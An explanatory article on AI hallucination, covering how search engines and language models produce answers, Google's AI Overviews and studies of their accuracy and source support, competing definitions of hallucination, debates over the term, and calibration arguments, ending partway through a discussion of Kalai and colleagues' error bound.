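# What AI hallucination is and how it differs from search engine error

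## What do a search engine and a language model each give a person who asks a question?

A hallucination is output from a language model that states something false or unsupported as fact. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on language models. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as a hallucination.

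A search engine finds pages that other people wrote and shows where they are, while a language model writes an answer of its own. A search can lead to a page that contains a mistake, is out of date, or is about a different thing with the same name. Hardly anyone would call that a hallucination, because the search engine didn't write the page. Since 2024, Google has put a summary written by a language model above some of its lists of links, so a person may now get both on one screen.

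### How a search engine finds pages

Google's *In-Depth Guide to How Google Search Works* (2025) divides the process into crawling, indexing and serving results. Crawling is necessary because no central register of web pages exists. A program called Googlebot discovers pages through links on pages Google already has and through lists of addresses that site owners submit. It then downloads the pages' text, images and video, except where site owners block it or a page requires a login. An algorithm sets how often Googlebot revisits each site, and Google detects a change to a page only after the next visit.

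During indexing, software analyses each downloaded page and stores the results in the index, a database spread over thousands of computers. When several pages have much the same content, Google groups them and picks the most representative one as the page it may show. Google also records details such as the page's language and the country its content concerns. Some pages never enter the index, for instance because Google rates their content as poor.

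In the serving stage, Google searches its index for pages that match a query and ranks them by its estimate of their quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors. These include the searcher's location, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Site owners cannot pay for a higher rank. The quality estimate is about the page, and the guide describes no stage at which anyone checks whether the page's individual statements are true.

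The searcher then sees a list. Each entry has a title, an address and a short extract or description, which Google calls a snippet. The claims in the list come from the people who wrote the pages. Google chooses which pages to show and in what order, which matters a great deal, but the searcher still has to pick a page, open it and decide whether to believe it.

The featured snippet was an early step away from this arrangement. Google introduced it in January 2014 and later explained in a blog post that the name refers to its reversed format, which puts the description before the link. A search for "Why is the sky blue?" brings up a box with a passage of explanation above a link to its source. According to Google's help page, the box appears when Google's systems estimate that a specific passage on a web page can answer the question. Voice assistants can read the passage aloud and name the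 page it came from. A featured snippet looks like an answer, and many people will treat it as one, but Google has copied the passage without rewriting it, so anyone who doubts it can open the page and read the same words in context.

### How a language model writes an answer

A language model, by contrast, is trained by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training software compares the guess with the actual next piece and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the right piece more probable. Over very many adjustments, the parameters come to reflect grammar, style and many facts, because information about Napoleon, for example, helps the model predict how a sentence about him continues.

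A language model's training cut-off is the date after which nothing entered its training text. Developers release the model some time after that date, and people keep using it for longer still. Its parameters stay the same throughout, so the model becomes more out of date as the world changes.

Answering a question uses the same ability to predict. Google's *Generative AI FAQs* describe language models as predicting the words likely to come next, given the user's prompt and the text generated so far. If the question is q and the pieces of the answer are w₁, w₂ and so on up to wₙ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

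P(w₁, …, wₙ | q) = P(w₁ | q) × P(w₂ | q, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | q, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one piece given the question and every piece before it. The model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Google's help page on generative AI gives the example of "Harry" followed by a blank, where the next word might be "Styles" or "Potter". The software does not always have to pick the most probable piece, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Early choices also affect later ones, so an answer that begins with "Yes" is likely to continue with text that fits a yes.

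Google's *Learn about generative AI* says that language models, unlike its search engine, "don't gather information at all" and instead predict words. The company made the same point to publishers in the autumn of 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026). This is a fair account of the mechanism, but it doesn't mean that a correct answer is a fluke. The most likely way to finish "The capital of France is" is also the true one, because people have written that sentence correctly so many times. Prediction works well where the training text is plentiful and consistent, but a model has much less text to draw on for a small museum's opening hours.

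A search index stores an address with every entry, but a language model has no record of where each statement came from, however good its answers are. Training leaves only the adjusted parameters. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but no label in the parameters links the passage to its source page. If a user asks for a source, a model working alone produces a title or an address piece by piece, as it does any other text, and that source may or may not exist. Developers give chatbots further training, partly so that they will decline to answer when an answer would be a guess. This can change how often a model guesses, but it does not give the model a record of its sources.

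### How the two combine

Retrieval-augmented generation is meant to supply the missing sources. The system fetches documents relevant to the question and adds text from them to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Chatbots that can search the web do a version of this. The model still writes piece by piece from probabilities, but the fetched text shifts those probabilities, usually strongly. If a fetched page lists an opening time, for example, the model is far more likely to write that time. Retrieval also gets around the training cut-off, because the page may be newer than the model.

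In May 2026 Google published a guide for website owners that explains how it applies retrieval-augmented generation to search (Google, 2026). According to the guide, Google's ranking systems retrieve relevant pages from the ordinary search index, and other systems review the information on those pages and generate a response with links to pages that support it. In a technique called query fan-out, the model turns one question into several related searches and runs them at the same time. For example, a question about how to fix a lawn full of weeds also triggers searches for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google also calls retrieval-augmented generation "grounding", a name that somewhat overstates what it does, since fetching a page does not by itself ensure that the sentence written from it agrees with the page.

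The most prominent product of this kind is the AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes a customised version of its Gemini model that works with the ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Google intends an Overview to appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and where Google has high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show Overviews for highly sensitive or dangerous topics, and they may not appear for breaking news.

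An Overview only partly summarizes the links underneath it. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected Google's results for 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. Of the web domains that the Overviews cited, 29.8% did not appear on the first page of results for the same query, so a reader who skims those links may miss some of the summary's sources. The researchers infer that Google selects sources for its summaries differently from the way it ranks links. Query fan-out might account for some of the gap, since a page can rank well for one of the extra searches and poorly for what the person typed.

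### How many people see AI Overviews

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in *I/O 2026*, the text of a speech from May 2026, that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. That figure doesn't show how often each user sees an Overview. When Xu and colleagues ran a set of queries, an Overview appeared for 13.7% of them overall, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. The overall figure should not be applied to all Google searches, because the researchers took their queries from Google's public list of trending searches and sent all of them from one location in the United States. Trending searches probably include a lot of the fast-moving news for which Google holds back Overviews. The gap between questions and other queries is more informative, because it shows that someone who types a full question is much more likely to get a written answer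 than someone who types two or three keywords.

Surveys suggest that most Americans have noticed AI summaries in search results. In February 2026, 60% of US adults said they ever read the summaries at the top of the results and 30% said they did not, according to Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026). In another survey, Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, 45% said they came across the summaries often or extremely often, 20% said sometimes, and 13% were not sure. These figures are self-reported, and Xu and colleagues point out that many users may not realise that a machine wrote what they are reading.

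Few of these readers were looking for a language model. A person has to open a chatbot, but an AI Overview appears in an ordinary search, and users cannot turn the feature off. After searching, they can select a filter called Web to see only text links, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Google also warns on that page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes".

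### An invented example: the clock museum

Suppose the fictional town of Wexcombe has a clock museum, and someone planning a trip in December 2026 asks, "Is the Wexcombe Clock Museum open on Mondays?" The museum stopped opening on Mondays in March 2026, and its website gives the new hours. An old travel page still lists it as open on Mondays. A museum with a similar name in another town is open on Mondays, as its website correctly shows.

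A plain list of links would probably include all three pages, in an order that depends on the ranking. The traveller would see each page's title, address and extract, and two of the extracts would mention Monday opening. The list doesn't settle the question, but the traveller can see that the entries disagree and that one of the addresses belongs to the museum itself. Another entry may name the wrong town. A traveller who clicks on the travel page and stops there will make a wasted journey. If Google also showed a featured snippet, it might copy the line about Mondays from the travel page and put it above the other results, with the link below.

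A language model without search cannot access any of these pages. If its training cut-off falls before March 2026, any text about the museum in its training data gave the old hours, and a likely answer is "Yes, the Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays." The training data may also have contained almost nothing about such a small museum. The model will then rely on what people generally write about museums, and since many close on Mondays, it could well answer "No, it is closed on Mondays." That would be correct, though nothing the model had learned about this museum supports it. Or it might abstain and suggest checking the museum's website. If it answers yes or no, the traveller gets one sentence with no web address, and it reads equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong.

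An AI Overview would start from fetched pages, quite possibly the same three. Google can also draw on the business details that owners keep up to date with it, which would help if the museum had updated its entry. If the summary is right, it reads "The Wexcombe Clock Museum is closed on Mondays" and links to the museum's own site. It might instead repeat the travel page's error and link to that page. Or it might take the Monday opening from the other museum's website and attach it to the name Wexcombe, with a link to a page that is correct about the other museum. The traveller would read much the same sentence in both cases and find the museum closed, but the first error comes from the source and the second is introduced by the summary.

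## Is a hallucination a false claim or an unsupported one?

Suppose an AI Overview tells the traveller that the Wexcombe Clock Museum is open on Mondays, links to the old travel page, and adds that the museum has a café. The claim about Mondays is false, although the linked page supports it. The museum does have a café, but it isn't mentioned on any of the linked pages. The claim about Mondays is a hallucination only if the word means a false claim, and the claim about the café only if it means an unsupported one.

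Researchers use "hallucination" both for claims that are not factual and for claims that are not grounded. A claim is factual if it is true, whether or not a source supports it. It is grounded if the source it is supposed to be based on supports it, even if that source is wrong.

### Early uses of the word

In image processing, engineers wanted software to hallucinate. The term goes back to a 1986 doctoral thesis by Eric Mjolsness. In 1999, Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a well-known algorithm for "face hallucination". A small, blurred picture of a face doesn't contain the exact line of an eyebrow, so this kind of software sharpens the picture by adding plausible detail, which may not match the real person.

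By the late 2010s, machine translation researchers were using "hallucination" to describe a kind of failure. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material". An example would be a fluent English sentence unrelated to the German one the system received. They described a method for provoking such output and found that many common designs of translation software were susceptible. This use of the word doesn't depend on whether the output is true, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false, and correcting the sentence isn't the translator's job.

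*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination in a machine-written summary as any span of words that the source document doesn't support. Paraphrases don't count, and neither does anything a reader could infer from the document. A true statement counts if the document gives no basis for it. One example in the paper is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's summary correctly placed the election in 2016, but the year was a hallucination because it doesn't appear in the article. The same summary called the politician "Zac Goldwin", and there was no Conservative MP of that name.

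The researchers took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction by the journalist who wrote it, and had four systems write one-sentence summaries. Three trained annotators compared the summaries and the journalists' sentences with the articles and marked the unsupported words. Depending on the system, between 73.1% and 79.3% of the summaries contained at least one word that all three annotators had marked, compared with 76.9% of the journalists' sentences.

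The journalists were presumably adding background rather than making things up, since a BBC introduction often contains details that the rest of the article leaves out. For example, if the rest of an article describes Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting the two, a reporter will still write "President Obama" in the introduction. Maynez and colleagues assumed that the journalists' sentences were true and did not check them. If the sentences were true, most of them still contained hallucinations by the paper's definition, which is a good reason not to read "unsupported" as "wrong".

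When the systems added unsupported material in 2020, it was usually false. Annotators checked the 1,869 machine summaries that contained such material against the articles, Wikipedia and Google Search. Of the best system's summaries, 26.9% were grounded, and all three annotators judged another 7.8% ungrounded but true. The remaining 65.3% were ungrounded and not unanimously judged true. The system with the largest number of true additions was the only one of the four that started from a model already trained on a large body of general text. Today's models have learned from far more text, so the 2020 figures probably overstate how often an unsupported addition is false now.

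Maynez and colleagues argued for accepting hallucinations that are true and make a summary better, though they noted that researchers had reached no consensus on true additions. A sports report, for instance, is more useful if its writer knows the game.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez and colleagues also divided hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. One summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", but the article, which names Khan and mentions the office of mayor, doesn't confirm that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document. For example, another system renamed the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith", though no Nigel appears in the article.

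Later writers kept the two terms but defined them differently. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination as one that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In its example, an article reports that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination, while one that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic hallucination, which may well be true.

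These definitions assume that there is a source. A chatbot working without documents has only the user's question and its training text, and writers differ on what its output should be checked against. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang et al., 2023) calls output extrinsic when neither the source nor an outside knowledge base can verify it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the training data in the check. Its example is a "Parisian Tiger" supposedly hunted to extinction in 1885, an animal that never existed.

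Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt. They asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the prompt has only one. They use "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. By that definition, a true fact that appears in a summary but not in the original article isn't an extrinsic hallucination, whereas in the 2022 survey it is a standard example of one. Readers therefore need to know which definition was used to calculate a rate of "extrinsic hallucination".

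### How the meaning shifted to "false"

Once chatbots were answering questions from their training alone, the natural complaint was that their answers were wrong. Facebook AI's *Blender Bot 2.0* (2021) said that earlier models such as GPT-3 "infamously hallucinate knowledge", meaning that they "confidently state information that isn't correct". Facebook AI reported that letting the new chatbot search the internet helped cut its hallucinations from 9.1% to 3.0%.

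*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) describes a change in how researchers used the word "hallucination". Because an unsupported addition can be correct and helpful, recent work on language models applied the word only to statements that were false or that nobody could verify.

Dictionaries went further and left unverifiable statements out of their definitions. The Cambridge Dictionary made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023 and added a new sense, in which an artificial intelligence that hallucinates "produces false information" (University of Cambridge, 2023). Dictionary.com chose the same word and defined it as producing false information "contrary to the intent of the user" and presenting it as true (Smithsonian Magazine, *‘Hallucinate’ Is Dictionary.com’s Word of the Year for 2023*, 2023).

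OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) also defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai and colleagues, whose paper that article presents, acknowledge a common alternative definition, in which a hallucination is output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They argue that their main result, a lower limit on how often a model will make errors, holds under either definition. Their proof assumes that the training data contains only true statements, which can't support a false one, so every false statement is also ungrounded.

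The argument works in only one direction, because a model that correctly guesses a stranger's birthday has produced a true statement with no grounding. The assumption is also unrealistic, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because real training text contains errors and half-truths. A model that learned the museum's Monday hours from the old travel page would make a false statement that is grounded in its training data.

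The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prefers the word "confabulation". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) first defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". A fuller entry later in the document adds output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system has already written in the same context. The term therefore covers unfaithful content as well as false content. NIST's definition, like Facebook AI's, also refers to confidence, which creates separate difficulties.

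Many researchers use "hallucination" in both senses. Huang et al. distinguish factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions or the supplied text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still defines the term as "nonfactual or unfaithful" text.

*HalluScore* (2026), a test of question answering, shows how hard it is to keep the two meanings separate in practice. It defines hallucination as "the generation of an unsupported real-world fact" and calls any other incorrect output an error. But its annotators label an answer a factual hallucination if it contradicts verified sources. They label it a faithfulness hallucination if it misinterprets the question, and they don't count a cautious answer as a hallucination. An invented detail that no source confirms or denies therefore fits the general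 definition but not the rule for labeling factual hallucinations.

### The four combinations

A claim can be true or false, and its source may or may not support it. Suppose someone asks a language model to summarise an old travel page about a clock museum. The page correctly reports that the museum has 300 clocks and wrongly lists it as open on Mondays. It doesn't mention the museum's location or prices. In fact, the museum is next to the railway station and charges for admission.

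| Claim in the summary | True or false? | On the page? | Hallucination for Maynez and colleagues? | Hallucination for OpenAI? | Hallucination for NIST? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The museum has 300 clocks." | True | Yes | No | No | No |
| "It is next to the railway station." | True | No | Yes | No | Arguably |
| "It is open on Mondays." | False | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Admission is free." | False | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

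A claim that is both false and unsupported is a hallucination by either definition, and most of the notorious cases are of this kind. For example, lawyers in the United States who used ChatGPT for research cited court cases that did not exist.

The sentence about Monday opening is harder to classify. It summarises the page accurately, so calling it a hallucination blames the model for an error made by whoever wrote the page. The traveller who relies on it still finds the museum closed, and probably doesn't care where the mistake came from. But that matters a great deal to someone trying to repair the system, because a better summariser would repeat the same wrong hours and only a better source would help.

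The detail about the railway station has done no harm so far, but a reader who opens the page to check it finds nothing there and can't tell it from the invented free admission. That is roughly why, according to the 2022 survey, most researchers treated extrinsic additions with caution even though some are true. NIST's wording doesn't settle whether this is a hallucination, since it isn't clear that a harmless addition "diverges" from the input.

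A true claim can contradict its source. Suppose the model has learned the museum's new hours elsewhere and writes in its summary of the travel page that the museum is closed on Mondays. This is an intrinsic hallucination under the 2022 survey's definition because it contradicts the page. Whether it is a fault depends on what the reader wanted from the summary. It helps a traveller, but a historian studying what travel pages used to say would call it an error.

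### A definition that names its yardstick

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, try to bring these uses together by making the source that claims are checked against an explicit part of the definition. They ask what it means to report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" when one research group checks claims against a document and another checks them against the world. Their definition, released in December 2025 and revised in June 2026, requires several choices before anyone can judge whether a claim is a hallucination.

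The evaluator begins with the reference world, W, which determines what is true for the task. It could be an article, a database, a chess position or the present state of the real world. Formally, W consists of a set of possible states, a set of possible histories, and rules about which states and histories can go together. In chess, these are the positions of the pieces, the moves so far and the rules of the game.

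The view function, V, specifies which part of that world the model can access for an input x. A summariser has access to the entire article, while a chatbot without search has no access to the outside world. The conflict policy, P, is a rule for which source takes priority when sources disagree. For example, a retrieved document might override the model's memory, or the museum's own website might override a travel page.

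The evaluator then splits the output, y, into atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be true or false on their own. The set of these claims is C(y). A truth function, T, gives each claim c one of three values: true, false or unknown. The output contains a hallucination if at least one claim comes out false:

y hallucinates with respect to (W, P) if and only if there is a claim c in C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

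One of the paper's examples is an article about a company that had revenue of $2.1 billion and missed analysts' expectations. The model's summary gives the correct revenue but states that the company exceeded expectations. The article is the reference world, so the claim about expectations is false, and one false claim is enough to make the summary a hallucination. In another example, a model given no documents answers that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. Jon Fosse won it, so the answer is a hallucination even though the model had no access to the reference world. V therefore helps explain why a model failed but doesn't directly determine whether its output is a hallucination. Retrieval may help if the model lacked access to the relevant fact, but retrieving the same page again won't help much if the model already had it.

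The paper opens with a puzzle about Sherlock Holmes. A model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and the question of where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Liu and colleagues suggest that a researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination and one who works on general question answering might not. Their scheme shows why both could be right:

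- Take the passage as the reference world, with a rule that it overrides everything else. The claim that Holmes has no address conflicts with the passage, so it is false and the answer is a hallucination. The claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't settle it.
- Take the real world as the reference, with a rule that real-world facts override the passage. Both claims are now true, and there is no hallucination.

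The reply "221B Baker Street" gets the opposite results if it means that a real person lives there. If it means that Holmes lives there in the stories, it is true in the real world too. So the verdict also depends on how the evaluator turns a sentence into claims, and Liu and colleagues leave that choice to whoever designs the test.

The value "unknown" greatly affects what the definition covers. In another of the paper's examples, a model answers a question about Freedonia, a country invented for a Marx Brothers film. It names a capital, which the retrieved document rules out, so that claim is false. It also gives a population of two million, but the document has no information on the population, so that claim is unknown. An answer that gave only the population would not be a hallucination under the definition.

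This definition differs from that of Maynez and colleagues. "2016" is one of the original examples of a hallucination, but it doesn't qualify here, because it is unknown if the reference world is the BBC article and true if the reference is the real world. The same goes for the museum's café. Liu and colleagues present earlier definitions as special cases of their own, but Maynez and colleagues' definition fits only with an added rule that anything missing from the reference is false. That rule makes sense for the buttons on a web page, because a button that isn't in the page's code doesn't exist. For a news article, it would wrongly make "2016" false.

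Liu and colleagues' definition is also in tension with their explanation of it. They describe hallucination as a fault in a model's internal picture of the world, and they want to exclude cases where a model could have signalled uncertainty but its training had rewarded confident answers. Their formal test can't exclude these cases because it depends only on the output. A wrong birthday, for example, is a false claim whether it came from a mistaken belief or a blind guess.

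The definition is easiest to apply in small artificial worlds. In chess, a program can use the position and the rules to check the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move, without a human judge. HalluWorld, a set of tests by Liu and colleagues, applies this principle to chess, simple grid worlds and computer terminals. Questions about the real world have no complete reference, and the researchers accept that an evaluator must use a limited and dated one, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a particular day. The test then measures whether the output agrees with that copy, so a model that is right about something that happened the next day may fail.

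Liu and colleagues also argue that a single definition is needed even though engineers already have separate tools for summaries and for factual questions. They say that without a common scheme, it is hard to see why a model can improve on tests of faithfulness and get worse on tests of fact. Google's AI Overviews seem to have done the opposite, becoming more accurate and less well supported.

### Two yardsticks for the same summaries

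Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times. Its questions came from OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi's software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the Overview, turned it into text, and then collected the passages that the Overview's links pointed to. The study covered 4,326 searches and had two rounds, one in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the Overviews, and one in February 2026, after Gemini 3 replaced it, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

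OpenAI's GPT-5 checked whether each Overview answered the question correctly. HallOumi++, Oumi's hallucination-detection model, checked whether the linked passages supported every claim in the Overview. About 91% of the February Overviews contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The linked passages supported 67% of all individual claims.

Between the October and February rounds, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56%. Together, these figures imply that roughly 54% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported in October, compared with 39% in February. Google's summaries had therefore improved on the question asked by OpenAI's definition of hallucination, but had become worse by the definition of Maynez and colleagues.

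Oumi's accuracy percentage covers only the answer to the question asked, while its support percentage covers everything in the Overview. A summary with the right answer and one unsupported aside therefore counts as accurate but unsupported, and a longer summary has more chances to include such an aside. Even a false aside doesn't affect the accuracy score. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* describes an Overview that gave Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death.

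The unsupported third of claims are not necessarily false. HallOumi++ can label a claim "inferred", "embellishment", "common knowledge" or "lie", but Oumi doesn't report how many claims received each label. A model with more knowledge may well add more true facts that its sources don't contain, which would raise accuracy and lower support at the same time. This is one possible explanation of the change, but Oumi's data can't confirm it.

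Some of the errors the Times reported are hallucinations by either standard. Asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the organisation's website, which lists Ma as a member, but still wrote that there was no record of his induction. This is a clear intrinsic hallucination, since the claim contradicts the website Google found. The Overview about the Bob Marley Museum is less clear. It gave the opening year as 1987, while the Times gave 1986, and its sources were a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. Without a rule for handling conflicting sources, it's hard to know what a grounded answer would have been.

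Google spokesperson Ned Adriance rejected the study, saying that it had "serious holes", that SimpleQA contains incorrect answers, and that its questions don't resemble what people search for. The Decoder adds that OpenAI selected questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate will be higher than on ordinary searches. Google prefers its own checked version of SimpleQA, which has about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. It also questioned whether a study of Google's product is flawed because it didn't use Google's own test.

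Oumi's reply largely addresses the complaint about wrong answers in the test, but not the complaint that the questions are unrepresentative, so the 91% shouldn't be read as the accuracy of AI Overviews in everyday use. Neither complaint is a reason to dismiss the gap between accuracy and support, because HallOumi++ compares the Overview with its linked passages and doesn't use SimpleQA's answers. Unusual questions could still have lowered the support figure, for instance if few pages address them directly.

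The support figure also has weaknesses. Oumi analysed only Overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages that its software could find. It assumed that Gemini had used only those passages and the pages' titles and addresses. Oumi acknowledges that Google may have used other parts of the same pages, or sources it didn't display. A claim supported only by text two paragraphs below the linked passage would count as unsupported. Human checks of the judging models were small. On a sample of 25 accurate Overviews, Oumi found no false positives from its detector and about 3% false negatives.

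Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like HallOumi, and its article about the study promotes the platform and offers new users free credits. It had not released HallOumi++ to the public when it published the results, so outsiders could not easily repeat the measurement. The figures may still be right, and the rise from 37% to 56% is harder to dismiss than either figure alone, because any constant bias in the detector would affect both rounds. But an independent repeat with a different detector would be much more useful than further argument about SimpleQA.

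### The dispute over the word

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception with no outside stimulus, such as a voice in an empty room. Language models produce false text, which is a different kind of failure. Huang et al., who use the word, find only a loose resemblance to the human phenomenon. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist quoted by the University of Cambridge, said the verb "hallucinate" implies "an agent experiencing a disconnect from reality". He thought the verb's popularity showed how readily people give software human attributes, but did not take it as a sign that people widely believe AI is sentient.

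Other critics think the word does harm. NIST notes in a footnote that some commenters on its document saw a risk in attributing human characteristics to software through terms such as "hallucination" and "fabrication". The computer scientist Mary Shaw has objected that the word presents plain errors as charming quirks of the system. If a calculator gave the wrong total, people would complain to the manufacturer rather than say it had hallucinated.

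NIST's alternative, "confabulation", comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients who fill gaps in their memory with false recollections, without intending to deceive. Beren Millidge argued for this term in a 2023 blog post. It fits a model that invents a birthday better than "hallucination" does, because the model lacks a fact and produces a fluent substitute. But it still describes something that happens in human minds, so the complaint in NIST's footnote applies to it too.

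In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed replacing the word "hallucination" with "bullshit". They use the term as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to distinguish a bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true, from a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are indifferent to truth because their purpose is to produce convincing text. On this view, "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests that something special goes wrong when the output is false, even though the same process produces true and false sentences.

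That describes the process correctly, and it corrects the idea that hallucination is a separate malfunction. But if "bullshit" applies to everything a model writes, it is an awkward replacement for "hallucination", because people still need a word for the sentences that are wrong. The claim that models are indifferent to the truth is also disputable, since developers now train them partly to give correct answers and to abstain when they have none. This training affects how often the output is true, though whether it amounts to caring about the truth is a philosophical question.

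Liu and colleagues argue for keeping the term "hallucination" because it is entrenched and trying to ban or replace it is unrealistic. In August 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, a reader commenting on Language Log's *Eliza reborn?* (2022) already described the term as entrenched while quoting Meta's explanation of it for users of its next chatbot. It now appears in dictionaries, in the names of tests and in years of research that a newcomer would struggle to find under another name.

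A new name would not settle the original disagreement either. NIST changed the word to "confabulation" and still had to decide whether it meant false content, content that diverges from the input, or both.

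## What does it mean to call the output confident?

Facebook AI and NIST both describe a hallucination as something a model states confidently. Confidence is a feeling in people, but researchers use the word for at least four things they can measure in a language model: an assured tone, a high probability for the words of the answer, agreement between repeated answers, and the fact that the model answered when it could have abstained.

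### How the four meanings come apart

Suppose someone asks a language model without search what year the Wexcombe Clock Museum opened. The training text hardly mentions the museum and never gives the year. The model assigns 1962 a probability of 12%, the highest of any year, and splits the remaining 88% among dozens of other years. It replies, "The Wexcombe Clock Museum opened in 1962."

The reply is confident in two senses, since its tone is assured and the model did answer. It isn't confident in terms of probability, which is only 12%, or consistency. The software picks partly at random among the probable pieces of text, so ten people who ask the question may well get seven or eight different years, each in the same matter-of-fact sentence.

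Answers can agree even when none of them has a high probability. If the software always picks the most probable piece, all ten people read 1962, but the agreement comes from the software's settings rather than from anything the model has learned. A model may also divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris", so that no single wording has a high probability even though every answer means the same thing.

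Tone is the easiest of the four to change. A developer can train a model to add "I may be wrong" to everything, including the answers it nearly always gets right. A model can also state its confidence as a number, but it generates that number the way it generates any other text. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* asked chatbots to estimate their own performance on a trivia task. Most were overconfident, both before and after answering, while Claude Sonnet was underconfident.

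If a definition of hallucination required high probability or agreement, it would exclude the invented 1962, which is a typical hallucination. "Confidently" in the Facebook AI and NIST definitions therefore makes most sense as a description of the wording, meaning that the model answers without expressing doubt. Some writers omit the word. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture at MIT, defines a hallucination simply as false information that a language model outputs.

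Other measures depend only on whether the model answered. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) calculates a hallucination rate from cases where a model answered when it should have abstained. One of its tests has 100 questions with no supporting evidence. Abstaining is the only correct response, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination.

Hedged statements are hard to classify under any definition of hallucination. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true". Their definition excludes the hedged version unless it makes a checkable claim, such as "X is 70% likely". Under this definition, "The museum probably opened in 1962" would not be a hallucination, even if the museum opened in 1974.

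### Why a model with accurate probabilities still writes false sentences

Calibration is the match between how sure a system is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that calibration leads to errors in base models, which are language models that have learned to predict text but haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues refined the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026).

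A base model that has learned nothing about a stranger's birthday can do no better than give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Those probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but the software then has to pick a date, and the resulting sentence will be false 364 times out of 365. Chatbots behave similarly. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn.

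The general proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Divide all the plausible texts a model could produce into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. Then set an exam in which half the items are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training data and half are errors picked at random. The task is to mark each item valid or invalid. Any language model can take this exam, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to mark a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

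error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate on the exam − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The term δ measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training source.

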